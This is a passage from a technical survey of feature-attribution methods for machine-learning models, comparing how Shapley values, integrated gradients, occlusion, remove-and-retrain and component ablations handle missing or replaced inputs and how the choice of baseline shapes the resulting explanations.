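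| Source of missing values | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal distribution | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal model, coin sets both | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal model, x₂ sets x₁ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

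In the conditional version, if we know that x₂ is 1, we also know that x₁ is 1. Adding x₂ first therefore raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its average contribution is 1/4. The marginal version draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so adding x₂ never raises the expected output. The marginal credits are the average of those in the two baseline rows, because half of the random draws are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1).

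All six rows satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own v. Anyone who thinks that some of them are wrong needs a further argument.

### Janzing's argument from interventions

Much of the dispute began with SHAP, a software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They defined v with the conditional distribution, which is hard to estimate, and used the marginal distribution as an approximation that would be exact if the features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that v should have been defined with the marginal distribution from the start.

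Their argument distinguishes a person's actual age from the number in the model's age slot. In normal use the two match, but an experimenter can type any number into the slot. To find out what the model does with age, we should ask about the slots. Setting one slot has no effect on the others, however closely age and work experience go together in the world. If we set the slots in S and leave the rest alone, the rest keep their ordinary joint distribution. In Pearl's notation,

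E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal version of v(S).

They also prove that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses, as it does to x₂ in the coin example. This violates the condition that a feature should get 0 if changing it never changes f, which is usually what people have in mind when they cite Shapley's dummy axiom in favour of an explanation method. It doesn't violate the dummy axiom itself, because adding x₂ to the empty set raises the value by 1/2 in the conditional game.

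The argument requires only that a program's inputs cause its output and that we can set one input without changing another. It is a strong reason to reject the conditional version as an account of how the model uses its inputs. But it doesn't favor the whole population over a single baseline, because filling the remaining slots from a chosen reference input is also an intervention. Janzing and colleagues use the population because they want to explain why an output differs from the *average* output.

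### Covert's argument from probability

Covert and colleagues base their treatment of missing features on what the model is meant to estimate. A classifier trained on loan records estimates the probability that an applicant with a given age, income and debt will default. They propose that when age is missing, the classifier's output should estimate the probability of default given income and debt alone.

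These estimates must then obey the rules of probability. For example, the probability of default at a given income should be the average of the probabilities for each age at that income, weighted by how common each age is among people who earn that much. Covert and colleagues prove that for any distribution q over inputs, exactly one way of removing features satisfies Bayes' rule and the rule for adding probabilities. That method draws the missing features from q, given the features that remain, and averages the model's outputs. They prove a matching result for models that predict a quantity instead of a probability.

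If q is the distribution of the real data, this is the conditional version. But the proof works for any q, so it supports the conditional version only for someone who has already chosen the real data distribution as q. Covert and colleagues call that the natural choice, and they acknowledge that other methods correspond to other distributions. Drawing each missing feature independently corresponds to a q in which the features are unrelated, and using a fixed baseline corresponds to one in which every input equals the baseline.

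The marginal version agrees with the real data when the features are independent, but otherwise it may not agree with any distribution. With the same coin and a model that outputs x₁ times x₂, the marginal version at (1, 1) gives 1/2 whether no features are present, only x₁ is present, or only x₂ is present. To match the value with no features, q must give (1, 1) a probability of 1/2. To match the value with only x₁, q must make (1, 0) as probable as (1, 1), and to match the value with only x₂, it must do the same for (0, 1). These three probabilities would add up to 3/2, so no such q exists.

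This is a serious defect if v(S) is supposed to be a prediction from partial information, but not if it is the average result of an experiment on the model's input slots, because the results of different experiments don't have to form a consistent set of beliefs. Covert and colleagues accept that the conditional version can make a feature look important when the model doesn't use it, and that interventional methods may be better for someone interested in the model's mechanism.

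### Uniqueness for a fixed baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, take a third approach by stating the axioms as conditions on the model f instead of on v. Their dummy axiom, for example, requires zero credit for any feature that doesn't affect f's output. They add two conditions from the economics of cost sharing. *Affine scale invariance* means that a feature's credit stays the same when its units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Demand monotonicity* means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its credit.

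They prove that, under some minor technical assumptions, the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the only method that satisfies these two conditions together with linearity, dummy and symmetry. (They treat efficiency as part of what it means to divide up a difference in output.) The proof rescales the problem so that the baseline becomes zero, rewrites the model as a difference of two functions that never decrease, and then applies an existing theorem about dividing a joint cost.

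The theorem shows how to assign credit once the model, input and baseline are given, but it doesn't help anyone choose the baseline. In the coin example, the attributions from baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy every axiom, even though x₁ gets all the credit under one and none under the other.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with estimating the conditional version directly from data. If every one of a patient's measurements is unique in the data set, any single measurement identifies the patient, and whichever feature we add first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model does. They trained a linear model on records of 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to features it ignored. Adding a tiny amount of noise would have made all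 ten credits identical. Treating similar patients as matches reduces the problem, but the credits then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

Another of their objections, that conditional values violate linearity, is weaker. Their example uses the functions y² and x and an input where both variables are 5. There, y gets 22.5 for the first function and 0 for the second, but about 13.25 for the sum. The first two figures come from treating each function as having only the variable it mentions. If both functions take both variables, y gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The example therefore shows that conditional credits depend on which unused variables we include.

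Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make that objection directly in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In the coin example, adding a third column that also copies the toss lowers the conditional credit of x₁ from 1/4 to 1/6, although the model is the same. An auditor who lists both a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy will get different figures from one who lists only the sensitive feature.

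### The baseline of integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients*, a common method for neural networks, also needs a baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The Shapley value switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step, whereas integrated gradients changes all the features gradually and together. The two methods can therefore divide the same change in output differently. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while the Shapley value attributes 170 and 46.

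Sundararajan and Najmi have a uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients too. It replaces demand monotonicity with *proportionality*, which requires the credits to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. That is why the first pair of credits is in the ratio 5 to 1. This theorem also takes the baseline as given. The formula always gives 0 credit to a feature that equals its baseline value, so with an all-black baseline image, the black pixels of a black cat get no credit for the prediction "cat".

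### Why the results do not conflict

The three approaches give different but correct results for the coin model, f = x₁, when only x₂ is present. If we set x₂ to 1 and take x₁ from a random row, the output averages 1/2. If we learn only that x₂ is 1 in some row, the expected output is 1. If we set x₂ to 1 and x₁ to its baseline value of 0, the output is 0.

The three results don't contradict one another, because each interprets "the output without x₁" differently. Janzing and colleagues assume that it describes an experiment on the model, Covert and colleagues assume that it describes a prediction from incomplete information, and Sundararajan and Najmi assume that somebody has supplied a reference input. Each conclusion follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is over which assumptions suit the question at hand.

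### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing between marginal and conditional Shapley values according to the purpose of the explanation. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only features that the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they also credit features that carry the same information as the ones it uses. The paper reports one experiment for each case.

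The first experiment used loans from the lending site LendingClub. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features twice, by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their average values in each ranked order and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

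This result was almost inevitable. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average changes the score by exactly that amount. The same holds for logistic regression, where the log odds are a linear score. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values measure, but it doesn't test whether they help real applicants, whose debts and savings may also change when they raise their income.

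For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the levels of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus some noise. They then trained a lasso model, a kind of linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional or marginal values did better than chance, but the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes at every position in the list.

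This is better evidence, since the researchers knew the right answer and the scoring method did not favour either version in advance, but it is still one simulation with a linear model. Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values as the lasso did with conditional ones. Estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. A scientist who wants correlated genes to share credit can therefore change the model instead of the baseline.

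The division by purpose is sensible, but it doesn't settle every case. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records from 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, yet it got credit under the conditional version because it correlates with some of the inputs. They suggest this could reveal when a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature. An auditor might want to know that and also which columns the model actually uses, but no single set of Shapley values provides both.

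### Causes in the world and realistic inputs

Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave out causal relations between the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) includes them by applying Pearl's do-operator to the features in the world instead of the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and the season affects the temperature. The marginal version gives all the credit to temperature. It also gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter. The causal version gives the season credit for its effect on temperature. If the causal arrow between the two features ran the other way, or if both had a common cause, the season would get no credit. The conditional version can't distinguish these cases, because the correlations are the same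 in all of them. The causal version requires at least a partial causal diagram of the world, and revising the diagram can change the explanation even if the model stays the same.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) instead change which orders count in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They drop the symmetry axiom, keep the other three, and use only orders in which known causes come before their effects. In their main test, a neural network predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, sex received the most credit, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 percent accuracy, because it helps to predict later features such as occupation and marital status. They draw missing values from the conditional distribution, so in the coin example,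 x₂ would get all the credit if it came first, even though the model ignores it. Heskes and colleagues point out another weakness. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is on, each input normally gets 1/4. Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first to the second changes the credits to 0 and 1/2.

A third group of proposals tries to avoid unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues give the example of "never married" combined with "husband", which marginal replacement can easily produce. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that matches the true function on all realistic inputs but differs elsewhere. Its test error is zero, but its marginal Shapley values can be drastically different from those of the true function. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by taking models that relied entirely on a sensitive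 feature such as race and changing their behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The feature then received no credit. The 2023 paper proposes keeping interventions but restricting them to the *data manifold*, the region where realistic inputs lie.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) estimates the conditional version instead, by training a model either to fill in the missing features or to predict v(S) directly. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the best solution to the second training task on a finite data set averages the outputs for rows that match the remaining features. With a flexible enough network, the method could therefore give equal credit to every feature of an unusual person. They also show that changing a model's behaviour on rare inputs can manipulate conditional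 values as well as marginal ones. Their alternative accounts for both the model's output and how common each input is, and they prove that it is the only choice of v that satisfies a new set of axioms. Those axioms include respect for the data distribution, so this result also depends on first deciding what the explanation should reflect.

### The baseline as a contrast

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, interpret the baseline as one half of a contrastive question, of the kind that philosophers ask about causes: why did the model give this output rather than the output for some reference input? In their example, a moving company's model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. Among applicants, 10 percent are women who are not good lifters, 40 percent are men who are not, 50 percent are men who are, and none are women who are. For a man who lifts well,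 the methods give these credits:

| Source of missing values | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal distribution | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Every combination equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, but only the last row gives them equal credit. Merrick and Taly explain the difference by breaking the marginal credits down into comparisons with single applicants. Compared with a man who can't lift, the recommended man gets a credit of 0 for being male and 1 for lifting. Compared with a woman who can't lift, he gets 1/2 for each. Compared with another man who can lift, he gets 0 for each. Weighting these comparisons by 40, 10 and 50 percent gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Being male gets little credit because most of the people in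 the comparison are men.

This is the most useful account of what a baseline does, because it turns a technical setting into a question that an applicant could understand. It also shows how much an average can hide. A rejected woman who lifts well should be compared with a man who lifts well, and her sex accounts for the whole difference between them. The conditional version doesn't fit this scheme, because it draws missing values from a different group for each set of remaining features. For a second model that hires all men and no women, it gives a man who lifts well 0.05 credit each for sex and lifting, which hides that the model uses only sex.

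A baseline may also reflect which features a person can change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with someone of the same age, so that all the credit goes to features such as education. They recommend averaging over many baselines when no single one is compelling.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values give good contrastive explanations even with a well-chosen baseline. The usual contrast is with the average output, which may not be an output anyone would expect. In the coin example, the average is 1/2, which the model never outputs. Averaging over all orders also mixes many contrasts, while people usually want one or two that matter to them.

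They also object to the formula itself. The uniqueness proof depends on the linearity axiom, but adding two games has no obvious meaning for a model, and a game theory textbook they quote calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with averages of zero. Removing any feature makes the expected output zero, so all the features get equal credit. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2, although the first is a hundred times the second. An equal split is defensible when every factor is needed, but it doesn't show a user which feature to change.

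Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead someone who wants to act on it. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single input, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value is 2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, because f is highest at x = 1, yet the positive Shapley value may suggest increasing x.

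### What researchers should report

In their July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use these methods. They cite earlier work in which six explanation methods ranked the same features, with a median correlation between rankings below 0.5. They argue that many such disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. The checklist includes the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the approximation used and the method's known weaknesses. Two items cover replacement values. Researchers should state the baseline or reference distribution, with the number of samples drawn from it, and whether v is marginal, conditional or based on a single reference.

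According to Sarpong and Commey, a feature's "Shapley value" is underdetermined if a study doesn't state the baseline. They count sensitivity to the baseline as a failure only when researchers don't report the baseline or present their result as the only correct one. For tabular data, they suggest using marginal values by default and discussing conditional values when features are closely related.

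Their sample report for a credit model lists the marginal version, 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. With those details, another researcher with the model and data could reproduce v(S) and try a different baseline. A loan applicant would need something plainer, such as a sentence saying whom the bank compared her with.

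## Experiments on removing parts of the input

Removing a dog's snout from a photograph leaves a hole that something has to fill, which makes the right comparison hard to name. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method called *occlusion*. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran an image classifier at each position, and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. As Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) explain in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, occlusion is the simplest way to summarise a feature's influence, since it compares the full prediction with the prediction when one feature is missing.

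Lin and colleagues prove one advantage of a fixed fill such as grey, which is that it preserves any limit on how far a small change in the input can move the model's output. Conditional replacement can loosen that limit, because the values that usually accompany an input may change abruptly from one input to the next.

But there is no good reason to choose grey over any other colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared baseline images for integrated gradients and found that the resulting maps of important pixels depend heavily on the baseline's colour. The method gives no importance to pixels that match the baseline, so a white baseline misses a polar bear's white fur just as a black baseline misses a black cat's fur.

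### Black squares as evidence

A blanked-out region can also push a classifier towards particular classes, whatever the rest of the picture shows. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this *missingness bias* in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They tested ResNet-50 on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which works by sliding small filters across the whole image.

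The researchers blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a few more at each step. With a quarter of each image gone, the predictions already had little to do with what was in the picture. With half gone, they were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which scattered black squares somewhat resemble. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least noticeable regions first.

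Other fills, including the average colour of the data set and a random colour for each pixel, gave similar results. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, partly because a blur removes less.

This is a serious problem for occlusion and similar methods. If the score for "flatworm" falls when black squares cover the worm, part of the drop may come from hiding the worm and part from the squares making the image look like a crossword.

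Jain and colleagues showed the effect on LIME, a popular attribution method. LIME switches off random sets of regions, 1,000 times in this experiment, and fits a linear model that predicts the class's score from which regions were on. Each region's weight in the linear model is its importance. The researchers ran LIME with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top regions under any two colours agreed little more than two random rankings would.

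A common test of whether an explanation is right is to delete the regions it ranks highest and see how quickly the prediction changes. In this test on ResNet-50, with black squares covering the deleted regions, LIME's explanation did no better than a random one or one made for a different network. The test couldn't separate good explanations from useless ones, because a black square changed the prediction wherever it was placed.

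### Leaving patches out altogether

Vision transformers let researchers come closer to actually removing part of an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a token labelled with its position, and passes the tokens to attention layers that accept any number of them, so researchers can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this with a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, the bias towards mazes and crosswords disappeared. The transformer's prediction either stayed the same or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. In the deletion test, the LIME explanation made for the transformer now beat the others, as it should.

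Part of this improvement comes from the architecture. The transformer was also much more robust than ResNet-50 when the researchers blacked out patches, although dropping tokens worked better still.

Dropping a token implicitly replaces it with another value, so it is one choice of replacement among several. An attention head's weights on the tokens add up to 1. If one token is dropped, the head divides that token's weight among the others in proportion to the weights they already had. The head's output is the same as if the missing token had contributed the weighted average of what the head reads from the others. This replacement is computed from the rest of the picture, and it seems to disturb the network much less than replacing the removed part with black does.

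### Correcting the output afterwards

Most convolutional networks can't drop patches, and many users can't change the model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) corrects the model's scores instead. In the paper's medical example of the bias, a classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour was still visible.

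They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

Σ p′(c) log [p′(c) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class c, p′(c) is the same share for masked inputs, and the sum covers every class. The result is 0 when masking leaves the shares unchanged.

The correction replaces the model's list of scores z with Wz + b. The researchers fit W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's original answer on the complete input. With two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. The fitting problem has no misleading local optima, and the model itself does not change. The correction works best when fitted separately for each proportion of masked features.

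Sridhar and colleagues tested this on eight medical data sets, of which three contained images, two exam questions and three tables. The measure of bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image set and from 0.102 to about 0.00002 on one tabular set. The correction often did better than retraining the model on masked inputs, although retraining did better on the brain scans. XGBoost, the model used for the tables, has built-in support for missing values, but using that support increased the bias on two of the three tabular sets.

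These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the measure depends only on class totals. A model that guessed at random in the right proportions would score a perfect 0. More reassuringly, the corrected models were also more accurate at every level of masking, and LIME and SHAP picked out more useful regions of the brain scans.

The correction pulls the answer on a masked scan towards the answer on the full scan, even when the mask covers the tumour. This makes sense for getting the best guess from what is left of the scan, but is less suitable for finding out how the original classifier behaves when the tumour is gone.

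### Training a new network without the pixels

If the trouble is that a network has never seen images with holes, one remedy is to train a network on images with holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test of attribution methods on this idea and named it *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
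2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A better attribution method should make accuracy fall further. The test covered 18 methods on three image datasets, with five networks trained for each setting.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of complete images correctly. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels lowered its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the original network must have failed largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

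The attribution methods did badly. Removing the 90 percent of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest left the new networks with 68.20 percent accuracy. This was higher than after random deletion, so random deletion had destroyed more useful information. A variant called SmoothGrad-Squared did far better. It adds noise to the image 15 times, measures each pixel's effect on the output each time, and averages the squares. Applied to plain gradients, it brought accuracy down to 11.09 percent.

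Hooker and colleagues used an artificial example to show that deleting features without retraining can mislead. Each input had 16 numbers, only four of them informative. They deleted the numbers in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until the 12 useless numbers were gone.

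But retraining produces a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, one coin toss sets both x₁ and x₂, and the model outputs x₁. If we delete x₁ and train again, the new model learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate. ROAR would then make x₁ look unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. The result shows that the data contain a second copy of the information and that training can find it.

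Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still informative because it means the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original network too. That is plausible for a well-trained network, but it is an inference about what such networks tend to learn rather than a measurement of the original network.

The benchmark may also reward the wrong property, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so deleting a solid blob destroys more information than deleting scattered dots. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects. The shape of a deleted blob can also reveal what the object was, and a new network can learn from that shape.

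### Training with words missing

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that retraining produces a different model to explain. They point out that when one trained model's confidence falls after someone replaces features, the replacement is clearly the cause. If the altered input had been normal for the model, "we would be talking about a different model".

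Hase and colleagues object to explaining a model's behavior with inputs unlike its training data. They call such explanations *socially misaligned*, because the explanations don't convey the kind of information people think they do. People who read that a word was "important" assume that this reflects something the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns to judge single words as positive or negative, and a researcher explains its judgments by replacing each word with a special mask token that never appeared in training. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that token, and that output reflects the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

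One remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but with half or most of its words removed at random. Across six data sets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

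The differences between removal methods were large in ordinary models. The researchers compared five ways of removing a word from the input of the language models BERT and RoBERTa: blocking attention to the word, inserting the mask token, cutting the word out, setting its vector to zero, and averaging over plausible substitutes from another language model. The first two did the least damage. On film reviews, setting the vector to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting the mask token did. Averaging over plausible substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

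Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that the input is unusual. This inference is doubtful for the plausible substitutes. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful", the sentence is still normal and the model *should* change its answer.

The training also changed how well explanations scored. One test keeps only the chosen words and measures how much confidence the model loses. On a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, a random search found small groups of words on which ordinary BERT was 1.5 points more confident than on the full text. BERT trained with gaps was 15.4 points less confident on the best groups from the same search. Ordinary BERT's high confidence on fragments therefore seems to be partly an artifact of how it handles gaps.

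A developer who trains a model this way and then deploys it can get explanations of the model people are using, which ROAR can't provide. The method can't explain a model already in service, because retraining produces a different model. The training also determines how the model handles missing words. By learning to predict the label from whatever words remain, the model learns the conditional version of removal, whether or not its designers intended that.

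### Substitutes that carry their own opinion

Plausible substitute words can distort Shapley values too. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT model labels negative. One step in computing the contribution of "plot" compares texts with and without it. A language model filling the gaps might produce "practice is fun but brief", which the classifier gives a 0.51 probability of being negative. Replacing "practice" with "plot" lowers that probability to 0.03. This comparison makes "plot" look strongly positive, but much of the difference may come from "practice".

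Lu argues that a good substitute word should give the model no information about the label. Such words are hard to find, so Lu's method gives more weight to samples in which the model's prediction from the substitute word alone is uncertain. On five text data sets, this weighting improved the scores of both random and conditional replacement, and weighted random replacement generally did best. Without weighting, random replacement scored better than conditional replacement on three of the five data sets, even though it produced less natural sentences.

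There are two reasons for caution. First, the published algorithm multiplies the model's output by the weight without rescaling, which shrinks the "without" side of every comparison. Even a word swapped for itself would get credit unless the model was completely uncertain about it. Second, the scores come from replacing the top-ranked words with padding, so the test of one replacement method depends on another.

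Lu also compared the rankings with those of a human researcher. With random replacement, the weighting raised the average correlation with the human rankings of film reviews only from 0.10 to 0.23. The human rankings did no better than the Shapley values on the padding tests, so a ranking that makes sense to a reader needn't match what the model uses.

### A healthy version of the same patient

In some medical images, the standard baseline looks like the disease. Doctors test swallowing by recording pressure along the gullet, and a patient whose muscles fail to contract has low pressure where there should be a pressure wave. An all-zero baseline also has low pressure there, so integrated gradients assigns almost no importance to the diseased region. A collapsed lung can similarly show up on an X-ray as a missing boundary.

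In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard for a medical baseline. The baseline should give the classifier no evidence of the disease, look like a real scan, and stay close to the patient's own scan. They use generative models to produce a healthy version of each diseased scan, then run integrated gradients from that version to the original.

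They scored each baseline by the share of credit that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower is better:

| Baseline | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred copy of the scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Average over 50 training scans | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| One random healthy patient | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Healthy version of the same patient (best result) | 72% | 85% | 60% |

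The healthy version did best on all three, but most of the attribution still fell outside the diseased region. On chest X-rays, it did only slightly better than a blurred copy. Using another patient's healthy scan didn't help much, presumably because patients differ in many ways unrelated to the disease.

The score tests whether the explanation highlights the region a doctor would examine, but the classifier may rely on other parts of the scan. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues found some evidence of this when they erased all credit outside the marked region from a map, then deleted pixels in the order the map gave. The classifier's confidence fell more slowly than it should have if only that region mattered. The researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the scan or reacting to the strange deletions, so they set the deletion tests aside. If the classifier does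 use other parts, an accurate explanation should highlight them and would score lower for doing so.

The explanation also depends partly on the generative model. If the generator fails to change something that the classifier relies on, the map can't show it. This dependence is reasonable when the question is why a patient's scan looked diseased rather than healthy, provided that the generator accurately models healthy scans.

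### When the network detects an absence

Some neurons in a network respond to the absence of a concept from an image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron is easy to build by giving it a negative weight from a detector for spaniel snouts and a positive weight from a feature common to setters. It will then be most active for a dog that looks like a setter and has no spaniel snout.

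Blanking parts of an image cannot reveal that a network relies on the absence of a feature. For example, a photograph of a setter has no spaniel snout, and covering any part of it with grey, black or blur does not add one. An attribution map of that photograph can assign importance only to what is there. In causal terms, the variable "spaniel snout present" has the value 0 and the alternative is 1, so removing the absence means adding a snout.

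To remove the absence of a snout, we have to decide which snout to add, how large to make it, and where to put it, whereas for an ordinary feature we have to decide what its absence would look like. Random replacement from other photographs would sometimes add a snout by chance, but a fixed baseline almost never would.

Hesse and colleagues looked for such neurons in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random or suppressing, meaning that it had given the channel its lowest activation. In VGG19, average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a suppressing one. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The random patches are a useful control because they disturb the image about as much, and they had little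 effect. The evidence is weaker for a vision transformer, where activation fell from −0.14 to −0.18 with a random patch and to −0.24 with a suppressing one.

The suppressing patches often came from closely related classes. For instance, parts of Leonbergers, a dog breed, suppressed a channel that helped to recognise border collies. These were a few illustrative cases, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

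Hesse and colleagues find absences with ordinary attribution methods by computing the credit for one class on images of other classes. For example, the snout in a photograph of a spaniel gets negative credit for "setter".

They used this to correct a biased classifier of skin lesions. In their training images, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did, so a network could learn the patch instead of the disease. A standard remedy penalises the network during training if the patch gets credit for the answer "benign". Hesse and colleagues added a penalty for negative credit towards "malignant". The table gives average accuracy on three versions of the test images:

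| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for using the patch's presence | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalties for presence and absence | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With the standard penalty alone, the network still classified most malignant lesions with a patch as benign, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Adding the second penalty raised accuracy on images without patches to 81 percent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased images. The network still relied partly on patches, since it correctly classified only 43 percent of malignant lesions that had one.

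## Experiments on removing internal components

Researchers who ablate a network's internal components have to judge replacement values by their effects. They can see that a black square is out of place in a photograph, but not whether 768 numbers are a plausible output for an attention head. Several researchers have removed the same component or circuit in different ways and compared the results.

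### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two kinds. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component's value carried about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by false information in the replacement. If a researcher resamples the output of a name mover head on the prompt about Mary and John, the model loses a signal for "John", which is deletion, and gains a signal for some other name, which is spoofing. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one. Alternatively, the new signal may conflict with the signals from other components, and the later layers may respond erratically to a combination that never occurred in training.

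Only deletion shows what the component contributed. To isolate it, Li and Janson ask for the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component. Their answer is optimal ablation, which holds component A at the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; A = a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, and M(X; A = a) is its output with A held at a. L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over inputs from the task. There is no formula for a*, so it is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it step by step with gradient descent, the method also used to train networks.

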